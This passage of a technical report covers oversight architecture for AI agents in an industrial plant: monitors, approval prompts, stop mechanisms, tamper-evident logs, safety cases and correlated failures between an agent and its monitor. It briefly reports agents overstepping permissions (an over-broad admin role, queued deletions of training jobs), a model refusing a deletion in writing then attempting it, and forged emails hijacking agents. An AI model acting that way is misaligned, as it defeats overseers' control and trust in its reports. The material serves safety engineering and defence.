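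| Agent-C | Solver that enforces rules about the order of actions | Followed the rules perfectly on retail and airline tasks |
| VeriGuard | Policy verified in advance, plus a light monitor | Cut attack success to nearly zero |
| ShieldAgent | Rules extracted from policy documents and combined with probabilities | Recalled 90.1% of the relevant rules |
| ToolSafe | Guard that checks each step | Cut harmful tool calls under attack by 65% on average, with about 10% better completion of harmless tasks |

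Plant operators choosing a monitor need to know how often it stops good work and how long it takes to decide, as well as its detection rate. A monitor that took five seconds would use up another 0.25 bar of the pump's pressure margin.

### Safe states for agents

Once a monitor has detected a problem, the agent needs something safe to do. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) suggests that it could keep observing but stop acting, work with reduced powers, or pass the problem to a person, which helps only if someone is ready to take over. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) includes reversing what the agent has done. Whether that is possible depends on the action:

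| Action | Before it happens | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Change the pump setting | Reject the change | Return to 6 bar |
| Write a work order | Hold it for review | Withdraw it, if no technician has started |
| Order a seal | Hold the order | Cancel it or return the seal |
| Send an email | Keep it as a draft | Send a correction, but the recipient still has the original |

Refusing an action can also be dangerous. Suppose the agent has shut a cooling valve for a repair, and the logic engine then times out and refuses the command to reopen it, leaving the reactor without cooling. When AgenticRei permits an action, it can attach a duty, such as reopening the valve within ten minutes. It can also alert someone if the agent misses the deadline, but the alert does not itself restore cooling.

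Ordinary software could open it automatically, but that might injure a technician who is still working on the line. The safe state therefore depends on the job in progress, and the plant's engineers have to define it for each job before the agent starts.

### The three-layer proposal

Bensalem and colleagues argued in May 2026 that no single layer of checks can make an agent safe. They proposed three layers and illustrated them with a robot that visits residents in a care home. The plant examples here are not from their work.

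| Layer | Question | Care-home robot | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Do the request and the rules allow this plan? | Reject a visit during rest hours | Reject a pressure change that a trainee requests |
| Operational | Are current conditions suitable? | Block a room where a clinical procedure is under way | Refuse a change while the backup cooling is out of service |
| Functional | Is the action going safely? | Limit the force of the robot's arm | Switch controllers at 9.35 bar |

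Each layer has a probabilistic contract, meaning that if a stated assumption holds, the layer guarantees a stated property with a certain probability. The guarantees form a chain. The user layer guarantees an authorised plan, which the operational layer assumes. The operational layer guarantees suitable conditions, which the functional layer assumes. If U, O and F mean that the three guarantees hold, then

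P(safe) = P(U) × P(O | U) × P(F | U and O).

With illustrative values of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, this gives 0.857. A second formula in the paper is also exact but gives 0.826 for the same robot, so the inputs can't all be true together. A third formula, which the paper calls a lower bound, gives 0.830, which is higher than the second formula's result. Because the inputs are illustrative, these results aren't evidence about a real robot.

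The argument against a single layer is that some of the information needed for safety isn't available until the robot acts. A check based only on the request can't determine whether someone will be in the corridor once the robot sets off, or how much force its arm will exert. According to the paper, any design that merges two of the layers must either make a decision without the necessary information or include the missing layer under another name.

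The paper reports no experiments. It cites a benchmark in which none of 16 agents scored above 60% for safety, but states that this result doesn't prove its argument.

The introduction promises four open problems, but the paper sets out three:

- **Estimating the probabilities.** Each step in a run depends on earlier ones, so standard statistical methods don't apply. Uncertainty grows with each layer, and layers that share a model can fail together. Replacing the model means estimating everything again.
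- **Coping with change.** An ordinary contract guarantees nothing once its assumption fails. The paper proposes guarantees that weaken gradually, but this requires a measure of how far a plan has strayed in meaning, and no such measure exists yet.
- **Several agents.** The user layer checks a person's authority but not the messages that agents send each other. The paper suggests a further layer that would trace instructions back to a person.

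### Are three layers required?

The timing argument shows that one check at the start isn't enough for a robot or a pump, but not that every agent needs three separately certified layers.

The proof assumes that the user layer must finish its check before anyone observes the world, because physical actions are hard to undo. But observing is usually harmless, so the plant could read its sensors first and then check both the request and the conditions in one step, just before the agent acts. Bensalem and colleagues would reply that this step contains two layers with a hidden boundary between them, and a hidden boundary does make each part harder to audit. But if every two-stage design that works is counted as having three stages, the claim that three are required is partly true by definition.

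Agents also tend to plan as they go. Whether the rules allow a repair may depend on whether the pump is faulty, which the agent learns only from the sensors. The user layer would then have to repeat its check after each new observation, so the three layers would no longer run in a simple sequence.

Many agents control no machinery. An agent that only orders seals has no pressure or movement to keep within limits, so the functional layer would serve no purpose. It might still need the extra layer for messages if it takes instructions from other agents.

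The three questions are still a good checklist for the plant's pump, and a standard could reasonably require answers to all of them for any agent that controls machinery. But the argument does not support requiring three separate layers in every agent.

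## Human approval, stopping and event records

A monitor can pass a decision to a person, but this helps only if the system shows the person what they need to know, waits for an answer and then acts on it. Designers have to build these abilities in, and the EU AI Act requires this for systems it classes as high-risk. According to VDE, a German engineering association, Article 14 calls for the provider either to build oversight measures into the system or to plan measures for the organisation that uses it.

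### Where an approval can sit

An agent can ask for approval before it starts on a plan, before it takes a particular action, or after it finishes a batch of work.

Having a person approve the plan is an easy way to catch a wrong approach. If the plant's agent plans to inspect six pumps, a supervisor may notice that two of them are out of service. But the agent can follow an approved plan and still take the pressure from a forged email. If it has to ask again before it changes the setting, the operator sees the proposed 12 bar in time to refuse it.

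People can review an agent's actions after a batch is finished if the actions can still be undone. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the coding agent Claude Code edits files inside a project without asking because the project keeps earlier versions. The plant could treat draft work orders the same way, provided that technicians don't see an order until a supervisor releases it.

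Work that passes to a sub-agent needs its own check. Inside the sub-agent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's request, so every task looks authorised. Claude Code therefore checks a task before handing it over, when it can still compare the task with the user's request. When the results come back, it reviews everything the sub-agent did, in case the sub-agent was hijacked by something it read. This review can add a warning to the results, but it can't prevent actions the sub-agent has already taken.

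### What the approver needs to see

An approval request that reads only "Set pump 4 to 7 bar?" gives an operator little basis for a decision. The screen should also show the present setting, the pipe's pressure limit, the source of the new figure, what else depends on the pump and whether the change is reversible. Ordinary software should fill in these facts from the plant's records. If the model writes the summary instead, a forged email it has read can influence both the proposal and the summary the operator uses to check it.

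The text of a command can fail to show its effect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which an employee asked for read-only access to billing data and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Someone who saw only the role's name could easily have approved it. Claude Code now automatically checks whether the destination of a code upload is public or private before allowing the upload. People who approve uploads also need to know which it is.

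An approval should also cover one exact action. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its automated check had let through and found that the check had usually detected the danger but treated something the user had said as broader permission than it was. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't permit the agent to overwrite the project's history. At the plant, if an operator approves 7 bar and the agent then changes the figure to 8, the software should discard the approval and request a new one.

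### When nobody answers

An agent should never treat silence as approval. Claude Code hands control back to the user after its automated check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If it is running with no user to ask, it ends the process. Ending the process is a sensible default for coding, where an unfinished job usually causes only a delay.

The plant can safely leave a new pump setting unapproved overnight, but not a request to reopen a cooling valve. Each kind of request therefore needs a time limit, a named substitute approver and an automatic fallback if nobody answers. If an operator approves a midnight proposal at six in the morning, the pressure reading behind it may be out of date, so the software should check the readings again before it changes anything.

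### Stopping an agent and everything it started

Typing "stop" into a chat window only asks the model to stop. A dependable stop command works through ordinary software and must reach everything the agent has started or queued. In one incident Anthropic describes, Claude queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automated check flagged them before they ran. Without that check, shutting down the agent might not have stopped the deletions, because a queue can carry out its entries after the program that wrote them has closed.

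At the plant, a complete stop could work like this:

1. An operator presses a button that sets a stop signal in software outside the agent.
2. The gateway in front of the tools refuses every new call from the agent and its sub-agents.
3. The identity server revokes the agent's token and all tokens derived from it.
4. The work-order and purchasing systems hold every queued or scheduled item that came from the same run.
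5. The software lists the actions already under way, so that someone can finish or reverse them.
6. The agent stays off, even after a restart, until a named person clears the signal.

Step 4 works only if each queued item carries the number of the run that created it. Engineers can test the whole sequence by starting a job with two sub-agents and a delayed order, pressing the button, and measuring the time until the last effect on any outside system.

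ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), known as TS 8200, defines terms for this. A control point is a part of the system's interface where someone can exercise control, such as a switch. In a transfer of control, one controller releases a set of control points and another takes them over. The definition allows for a confirmation that the transfer has happened but doesn't require one. The plant should require it, because without it the operator and the agent could both send settings to the same pump.

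### What people do with approval prompts

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier report gave 93%. A careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so these rates don't prove that users are careless.

In one experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and one approval prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Claude Code's automated check, a model that judges each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue probably explains much of the drop, but some of it may arise because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

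Adding the testers to the automated check would have helped very little. They refused only six of the 116 commands that the check let through, so the two together would have stopped 89.6% instead of 89.0%.

The testers had no stake in the code, and Anthropic published the study to support replacing prompts with its own product. A control-room operator who knows the pump would probably do better. But the result was so poor that a safety case shouldn't count routine approvals as a strong safeguard without measurements from the plant itself.

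Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those using the automated check. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

Developers may face dozens or hundreds of approval decisions a day, and this workload also leads people to switch prompts off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. An approval point in the design may therefore be missing from the running system, so inspectors have to check the settings in use.

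### Asking less often

This evidence supports the objection that frequent approval prompts become a formality. Worse, they can shift the blame for an agent's mistake onto an operator who had no real chance of catching it. The usual response is to require approval only for actions that are irreversible or could do serious harm.

Requiring approval for fewer requests can give the operator more time to review each one. Suppose the plant's agent makes 200 requests a day. Reviewing them all at 30 seconds each takes 100 minutes, and none gets much thought. If only five need approval, the operator can spend ten minutes on each, or 50 minutes in total.

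Some evidence suggests that people look harder at larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for individual permissions. However, many users may reject a plan because they want something different, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangers they catch. Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so asking less often won't be enough unless the screen also makes the danger obvious.

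Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. In its earlier report, it conceded that the automated check was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action. At that time, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

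If the agent asks people for approval less often, the plant's list of high-risk actions itself becomes a safeguard, because nobody reviews actions that aren't on it. Ordinary software should apply the list, so that the agent can't decide for itself that an action is minor.

The plant can also measure its operators' attention. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, lists "forced error" in its guideline on human oversight. The plant could, for example, occasionally show operators plainly wrong proposals, with the connection to the pump disabled, and count how many they refuse.

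### What a log needs to contain

Suppose an operator accepts the agent's proposal to raise pump 4 from 6 to 7 bar, and a seal fails that night. To reconstruct the action, an investigator would need roughly these fields:

| Field | Example | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 09:14:07 UTC, 3 March | The order of events |
| Run and step | Run 812, step 14 | Which steps led to this one |
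| Agent and versions | Maintenance agent, with the versions of its model, instructions and software | Whether engineers had tested this system |
| Person and permission | The supervisor's request and the agent's token | Whose authority the agent used |
| Inputs and their sources | A sensor reading of 5.7 bar and the full text of a supplier's email | Where the figure of 7 came from |
| Exact request | Set pump 4 to 7 bar | What the agent proposed |
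| Checks | Pressure rule, version 5, passed | Which safeguards ran |
| Approval | The screen shown, the operator's name, the answer and its time | What the operator knew |
| Result | Controller at 7 bar, measured pressure 7.1 bar | What actually happened |

ISO and IEC are writing 24970, a general standard for AI logs. The 2025 draft lists common parts of a log entry, including a time, a source, a code for the type of event and the recorded data. Logs must let people trace connections between events where this is feasible and necessary to manage risk. The technical documentation must also cover failures, such as what the system does when log memory is full. At the plant, the safest response is to delay any new pump setting until logging works again.

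A European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines events to include expected changes that don't happen, such as a valve that nobody reopens. A log of tool calls alone would not record this. Where harm could be irreversible, the draft also requires the provider to keep logs for longer, until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. This matters if the agent orders the wrong seal and the seal takes weeks to leak.

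### Keeping the agent out of its own log

An agent with write access to its log could hide a mistake, or delete old entries to free up disk space. Under Claude Code's default rules, the automated check should block attempts to disable logging, but it relies on a model to recognise them. It is safer if the software that runs each tool writes the entry to storage that the agent has no credentials for. The 24970 draft requires organisations to identify what they need to protect a log's integrity, but it allows the logging component to be inside or outside the AI system, so the plant would have to add the stricter rule itself.

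A chain of fingerprints makes later tampering visible. For each entry e_i, the software computes

h_i = H(e_i, h_{i−1}),

where H is a function that turns any text into a short, practically unique code. Changing one entry changes its code and every code after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the plant should regularly copy the latest code to a separate system.

The log should include the model's explanation of its behaviour, but only as the agent's account. A model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its action, and in the tests by Yu and colleagues, several models refused a deletion in writing and then attempted it. Anthropic removes Claude's own messages before its automated check judges an action, so that Claude's arguments can't lead the check to a bad decision. When Anthropic tried including both those messages and the tools' results,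 the check became worse at detecting when Claude had overstepped.

The explanation can still help investigators decide what to look into. Anthropic notes that a model's written reasoning may reveal a harmful intention behind actions that look innocent. Investigators also need the tool results that the automated check doesn't use, because without them they can't tell whether the agent found the figure of 7 in a document or made it up.

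### What the standards and the AI Act ask for

Most of the standards on oversight and logging are unfinished. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, listed all four drafts in this table as under development in July.

| Document | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Controllability, including transfer of control | Published April 2024 |
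| ISO/IEC 42105 | Guidance on human oversight | Draft, ballot opened November 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | Final draft stage, June 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging under the AI Act | Draft, out for comment from May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight under the AI Act | Draft, out for comment from July 2026 |
| IEEE 7001 | Transparency of autonomous systems | Published, 2021 edition |
| IEEE 7009 | Fail-safe design of autonomous systems | Published, 2024 edition |

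ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), the draft of 42105, extends TS 8200 to human control and monitoring in any kind of organisation. Because it is guidance, it is unlikely to give an inspector firm grounds to fail a plant. The logging standard is further along. According to Smith (2026) in *Two standards, one architecture*, 24970 supplies its technical foundation and the European draft connects that foundation to the AI Act.

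IEEE 7001 sets measurable levels of transparency for different groups, including users and accident investigators, so a plant could choose the level of record-keeping an investigation would need. IEEE 7009 covers ways to design and test a system's ability to fail safely. Both standards apply to autonomous systems in general, and neither specifies where an AI agent should ask for approval.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. CEN interprets this to mean that the logs must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet that requirement and still not explain an accident. For example, it might show that the agent was the approved version and was doing its intended job, but omit the email that supplied the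 wrong pressure.

According to VDE's summary of Article 14, people must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it while it runs, interpret its output correctly, override or reverse that output, and intervene, for instance with a stop button. Oversight must also guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. An inspector can check a stop button in minutes, but needs repeated tests with planted errors to find out whether operators still question the agent's proposals after months of accepting them.

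## How an architectural requirement supports a safety case

An inspector can confirm that the plant has a trip, a stop button and an event log without learning whether the plant is safe. To connect these components to a claim about harm, a safety case has to establish separately whether each one is present, whether it works, and whether it is enough to support the claim.

A wiring diagram and a look inside the control cabinet show that the pump's pressure trip is present. Engineers can show that it works by raising the pressure at the switch and watching the pump stop. Whether the trip is enough depends on the hazard. It isn't enough to protect a technician who opens a pipe at 6 bar, even if it passes every test. Architecture standards mostly deal with whether a component is present, but they can help show whether it works and is enough by keeping it simple enough to test and analyse.

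### A safety case for the plant's agent

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) lists the main elements: goals (the claims), strategies for arguing them, evidence, context, assumptions and justifications. A hollow diamond marks a branch that still needs work. Engineers also look for defeaters, reasons a step in the argument might be wrong.

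For the plant, the top claim could be that the pipe at pump 4 will burst from excess pressure less than once in 1,000 years. This figure is invented, and a real plant might need a much stricter one. The claim's context is the pump, the pipe, the liquid, and an agent that can propose settings, write work orders and order parts. It should also include operating conditions, such as the trip being in service. Bensalem and colleagues would add access rules and who is present.

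The argument is that the pipe survives even if the agent proposes the worst possible setting and the operator approves it. Because approval prompts performed poorly in tests, the safety case does not count the operator's approval as a safeguard.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't change the setting itself | The controller's list of accounts, and a test with a program that requests every tool | An old service account has write access |
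| The trip stops the pump at 10 bar | Wiring diagram and yearly test records | Dirt blocks the line to the pressure switch |
| The agent can't weaken the trip | The trip has no network connection | The agent manages the work orders for the trip's tests |
| The pipe and seals withstand 10 bar | Pressure tests and inspections | The agent ordered the wrong seal |

The last two defeaters are easy to miss because neither appears in the wiring diagram. If the agent closes a work order for a test that nobody did, a broken trip could go unnoticed for years. A standard approximation for a single switch shows how much this matters:

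average chance that the trip fails when needed ≈ λT/2

Here λ is the rate of failures that only a test would reveal, and T is the time between tests. Suppose λ is 0.01 a year. Multiplying the result by how often the pressure reaches 10 bar gives a rough frequency for burst pipes.

| Situation (illustrative) | Pressure reaches 10 bar | Trip fails when needed | Pipe bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent, yearly tests | Once in 100 years | 0.005 | Once in 20,000 years |
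| Agent's proposals raise the pressure more often | Once in 10 years | 0.005 | Once in 2,000 years |
| The agent also closes test orders, so real tests happen every five years | Once in 10 years | 0.025 | Once in 400 years |

The third row defeats the claim, but the second does not. A rule that only technicians can close orders for trip tests would remove this defeater, and an inspector could check the rule in the work-order system's permissions. Removing a specific reason to doubt a specific claim is probably the clearest way an architectural requirement can support a safety case.

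Language models can also suggest defeaters. However, *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) notes that most systems for writing safety cases rely on the model's general knowledge rather than the product's own documents. Their arguments can have the right form and still be unsound. A model that didn't know who manages the trip's tests would be unlikely to find the problem above.

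### Integrity levels in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. It starts from a safety function, such as "stop the pump at 10 bar", and assigns it one of four safety integrity levels (SIL). For functions needed no more than once a year, the levels set these ranges:

| Level | Average chance of failure when needed |
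|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

With yearly tests, the trip's 0.005 falls in the range for SIL 2. With a test every five years, it drops to SIL 1.

These figures concern random hardware failures, such as a worn contact. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the design or procedures, and it recurs whenever the same conditions occur. If someone calculated the pressure limit wrongly, a second identical switch would repeat the error. IEC 61508 therefore also prescribes development methods, which get stricter at higher levels.

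The standard also sets architectural limits, which cap the level a design can claim according to how many hardware faults it can survive and how many of its faults are safe or detectable. A single channel of complex electronics may fall short of SIL 3 even if its calculated failure rate is low enough, in which case the designer has to add a second channel. The two channels must be independent enough that one fault doesn't disable both.

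IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for process plants, allows at most a tenfold reduction in risk to be claimed for an ordinary control system that serves as a layer of protection outside the safety system. If the plant's software gateway counted as ordinary control equipment, the safety case could claim no more than that for it, however well the gateway did in tests.

### Splitting a requirement in ISO 26262

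ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades requirements from ASIL A to the strictest, ASIL D. Ordinary quality management (QM) covers anything below ASIL A. The standard lets designers split a requirement between two elements, a step known as decomposition, if each can meet the safety requirement by itself. An ASIL D requirement can become:

- ASIL B for each of two elements
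- ASIL C for one and ASIL A for the other
- ASIL D for one and QM for the other

Suppose a car must never brake hard on a motorway without a reason. Engineers could assign the QM part of this requirement to a complicated planning program and the ASIL D part to a small, carefully developed limiter. This arrangement resembles a verified monitor around an unverified controller.

The split is valid only if the elements are sufficiently independent, and engineers have to look for failures that could affect both. A shared power supply or speed sensor could invalidate the split. Decomposition also doesn't relax the targets for random hardware failures. Designers can therefore use it to concentrate the hardest development work in a small component, but they can't use it to justify relying on two poor components in place of a good one.

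### Independence in nuclear plants

IEEE 7-4.3.2-2026 covers programmable devices in the safety systems of nuclear power plants, according to the scope on the page for an older edition, IEEE's *Criteria for Digital Computers in Safety Systems of Nuclear Power Generating Stations* (2010). IEEE SA (2026) lists the new standard among the revisions approved at its May and June meetings. The 2026 edition supplements IEEE 603, the general standard for nuclear safety systems, and together they set minimum functional and design requirements.

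The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has published guidance on the 2016 edition, and the details could differ for the new one. The draft, NRC's *Criteria for Programmable Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems of Nuclear Power Plants* (2022), shows how concrete independence can get:

- The same input signals must always produce the same output signals.
- A watchdog timer, which detects a frozen processor, should be independent of that processor and put the system's output into a fail-safe state by itself.
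- Faults in ordinary equipment must not spread to safety equipment.
- Nobody should be able to send software instructions to a safety processor while it is in service.
- Self-diagnosis should not make the safety system more complex.

The NRC's *Criteria for Programmable Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems of Nuclear Power Plants* (2023) is the final guide. A language model that can give different answers to the same prompt would fail the first condition. At the chemical plant, the same principles would let the agent read the trip's status but not send anything to the trip.

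The draft's independence measures address accidents and unintended access. The draft leaves malicious attacks to a separate cybersecurity rule, so a plant that copied only these measures would still need to analyze forged emails.

The NRC's *Final Revision to Branch Technical Position 7-19* also gives guidance on common-cause failures from hidden design faults. An IEEE project, P63160, will describe how to analyse and document defences against common-cause failures, but its scope excludes criteria for judging whether a defence is adequate. Even in this field, then, a standard can cover the analysis thoroughly and leave that judgement to others.

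### Why designers often keep AI outside the safety function

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, applies these ideas to AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the identical text as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). According to the report, mature functional safety standards don't cover AI, and some forbid it. The report gives an example of how to classify an AI component by its role and by the methods available to assure it.

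| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | A model decides when to stop the pump |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no automatic decisions | A model looks for signs that the pressure switch is wearing out |
| B1 | Helps develop a safety function that can decide automatically | A model helps write software for a programmable trip |
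| B2 | Helps develop a safety function that can't decide automatically | A model helps design a pressure display for operators |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The agent's proposals make the trip act more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | An agent orders gloves |

Under TR 5469, engineers can assure a Class I technology with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and nobody yet knows which methods would be enough for Class III. TR 5469 places deep learning models mostly in Class II or III, although the ordinary software libraries they run on may be Class I. A large general-purpose language model probably belongs in Class III.

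That would be a problem for the plant's agent, which can change how often a safety system has to act. TR 5469 gives such a change as an example of level C. At that level, according to the report, there are no known suitable methods for Class III technology. At level D, existing safety principles apply to every class, because the technology is separate enough that its mistakes can't affect the safety function.

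The plant could move the agent towards level D by having ordinary software reject any proposal above 8 bar and by allowing only technicians to close orders for trip tests. The engineers could then defend the claim about pump 4 without predicting how the model behaves. They could also replace the model without reopening that part of the case, provided the new one had the same access.

TR 5469 recommends a robust architecture over improving the AI alone, and describes three patterns. A simple fallback can take over from the AI, a supervisor can restrict it to safe actions, or several models can vote. A supervisor can be too strict, however. If the plant's supervisor allowed only settings between 5.9 and 6.1 bar, the agent's proposals would be almost useless.

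Keeping AI out also gives up some safety benefits. A pressure switch can't detect that a technician is about to open a pipe, but a model analysing a camera feed might. TR 5469 acknowledges that AI may offer new ways to reduce risk. Such a model could be a useful extra safeguard, as long as the safety case doesn't depend on it.

TR 5469 describes methods but sets no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to add them. In April 2023, the ISO/IEC committee for AI agreed to hold a ballot on starting the work and approved a joint group with IEC's SC 65A, the subcommittee responsible for IEC 61508. According to DIN, the German standards body, part 1 will set requirements for architectures as well as processes and methods. BSI describes part 2 as guidance. Part 3 will give examples. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* lists part 3 as a committee draft whose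 comment period closed on 11 April 2026. A draft at that stage can still change a lot.

### When the agent and its monitor fail together

Suppose a second model checks the agent's proposals, and that each of the two fails on 1 in 100 demands. These figures are illustrative. If the failures are independent, both fail on

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000 demands. Now suppose that 10% of each one's failures come from a shared cause, such as a misleading email that both read. The rate for both failing becomes

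(0.009)² + 0.001 ≈ 0.00108,

which is about eleven times worse.

More than 90% of this total comes from the shared cause, so halving the failures that the monitor doesn't share with the agent would cut the combined rate by only about 4%. Giving the monitor the plant's own data sheet instead of the email could reduce the rate far more.

IEC 61508 includes a method for estimating the fraction of hardware failures that two channels share. It scores factors such as whether the channels use the same cables or maintenance staff, and the resulting estimates are generally up to about 10%. No comparable method exists for two language models, so the plant has to use experimental results.

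### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models judge whether statements were true. They calculate how often two models both accept a false statement from the models' error rates, p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors, ρ:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

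The average correlation for the models' answers was 0.25. The table applies the formula to the plant's invented rate of 1 in 100.

| Correlation | Both fail | Share of the agent's failures the monitor catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| 0.1 | About 1 in 920 | 89% |
| 0.25 | About 1 in 390 | 74% |

At a correlation of 0.25, the monitor makes the system about four times safer. That is a worthwhile gain, but much smaller than the factor of 100 calculated by assuming independent errors. The plant's real figure could be quite different because the models were judging fixed statements and had error rates much higher than 1%. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's output.

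Buying the monitor from a different company may do little to prevent both models from accepting the same false statement. Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgements from their internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false statement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that rate rose slightly. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the plant would do better to measure the pair it plans to use than to rely on the makers' names.

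Other studies find that models' errors overlap strongly. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. If it continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes may get past a monitor of similar ability.

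Adding more judges doesn't help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate. With k judges and an average correlation of φ between their errors, the number of effective votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

For nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.18 effective votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel never clearly beat its best member. Some of the shared errors may reflect ambiguous questions, since the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people chose. *SynthAVE* (2026) found a similar 2.6 effective votes from 21 judge configurations on online shopping data, although its panel did beat every individual judge.

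Using another kind of AI may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that the language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

Overlapping errors also occur in software written by people. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority result. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions by programmers at two universities and found that they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI. In a million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected from independent failures. Many of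 the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million tests from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. A second model is therefore useful to the plant, but if the work-order form doesn't record whether a line is under pressure, both models may make the same error. Adding that field might prevent more errors than adding a third model.

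Gorbett and colleagues also offer a simple check that doesn't require knowing the right answers. The plant could ask both models whether line 4 is under pressure and, separately, whether it isn't. If both models answer yes to both questions, they must have shared an error. The check can refute a claim of independence, but it can't establish one because it misses cases where both models give consistent but wrong answers.

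### How many tests would be enough?

Testing the agent and monitor together avoids having to assume independence, but it takes many trials. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the bound

p ≈ 3/n

with 95% confidence. Showing a rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a single failure. One failure would raise the requirement to about 47,000.

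Testing the agent and the monitor separately takes far fewer trials than testing them together, but it relies on the assumption that they fail independently. About 300 trials without a failure would support a failure rate of 1 in 100 for the agent, and another 300 would do the same for the monitor. If their failures are independent, multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 10,000 after 600 trials. The assumption replaces more than 29,000 trials, so the safety case needs good evidence for it.

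Engineers can get that evidence by collecting the agent's failures and counting how many the monitor misses. But an agent that fails on 1 in 100 demands needs about 30,000 demands to produce 300 failures. Engineers can get failures faster by writing misleading emails, though they then have to show that these failures resemble the ones in real operation.

The trials also have to be representative. The engineers learn little more from thirty thousand copies of one email than from one copy. TR 5469 points out that statistical evidence depends on the test data being similar enough to the data in use, and recommends testing rare but severe events more often than they occur. The bound doesn't cover an attacker who keeps changing the email until it works, and a new model may require a new set of trials.

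Engineers understand how the trip works and have failure records for similar switches, so it doesn't need 30,000 tests. A safety case that relies on the trip is therefore much easier to support than one that relies on two models, at least for the hazard the trip covers.

### Arguing safety without a fixed design

UL 4600, first published in 2020, mainly concerns self-driving vehicles. Unlike standards that prescribe an architecture, it requires a safety case without prescribing a design or tests to pass. It lists many topics that the case must address, such as unusual road users and faulty maintenance, and calls for an independent assessment. Developers must also track indicators during operation that could reveal a false assumption. At the plant, one indicator could be how often the pressure passes 9 bar. If the safety case assumes this happens once in ten years and it happens twice in a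 month, the case needs revision.

This avoids tying developers to today's designs, but the assessor then has to judge whether an argument is convincing. For agents, it seems sensible to combine fixed rules for boundaries that an inspector can check with a safety case for everything else.

AMLAS, a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, provides a way to argue for the machine-learning component itself. It has six stages:

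1. Define the component's role and its share of the system's safety requirements.
2. Turn these into requirements for the model.
3. Collect suitable data.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify it.
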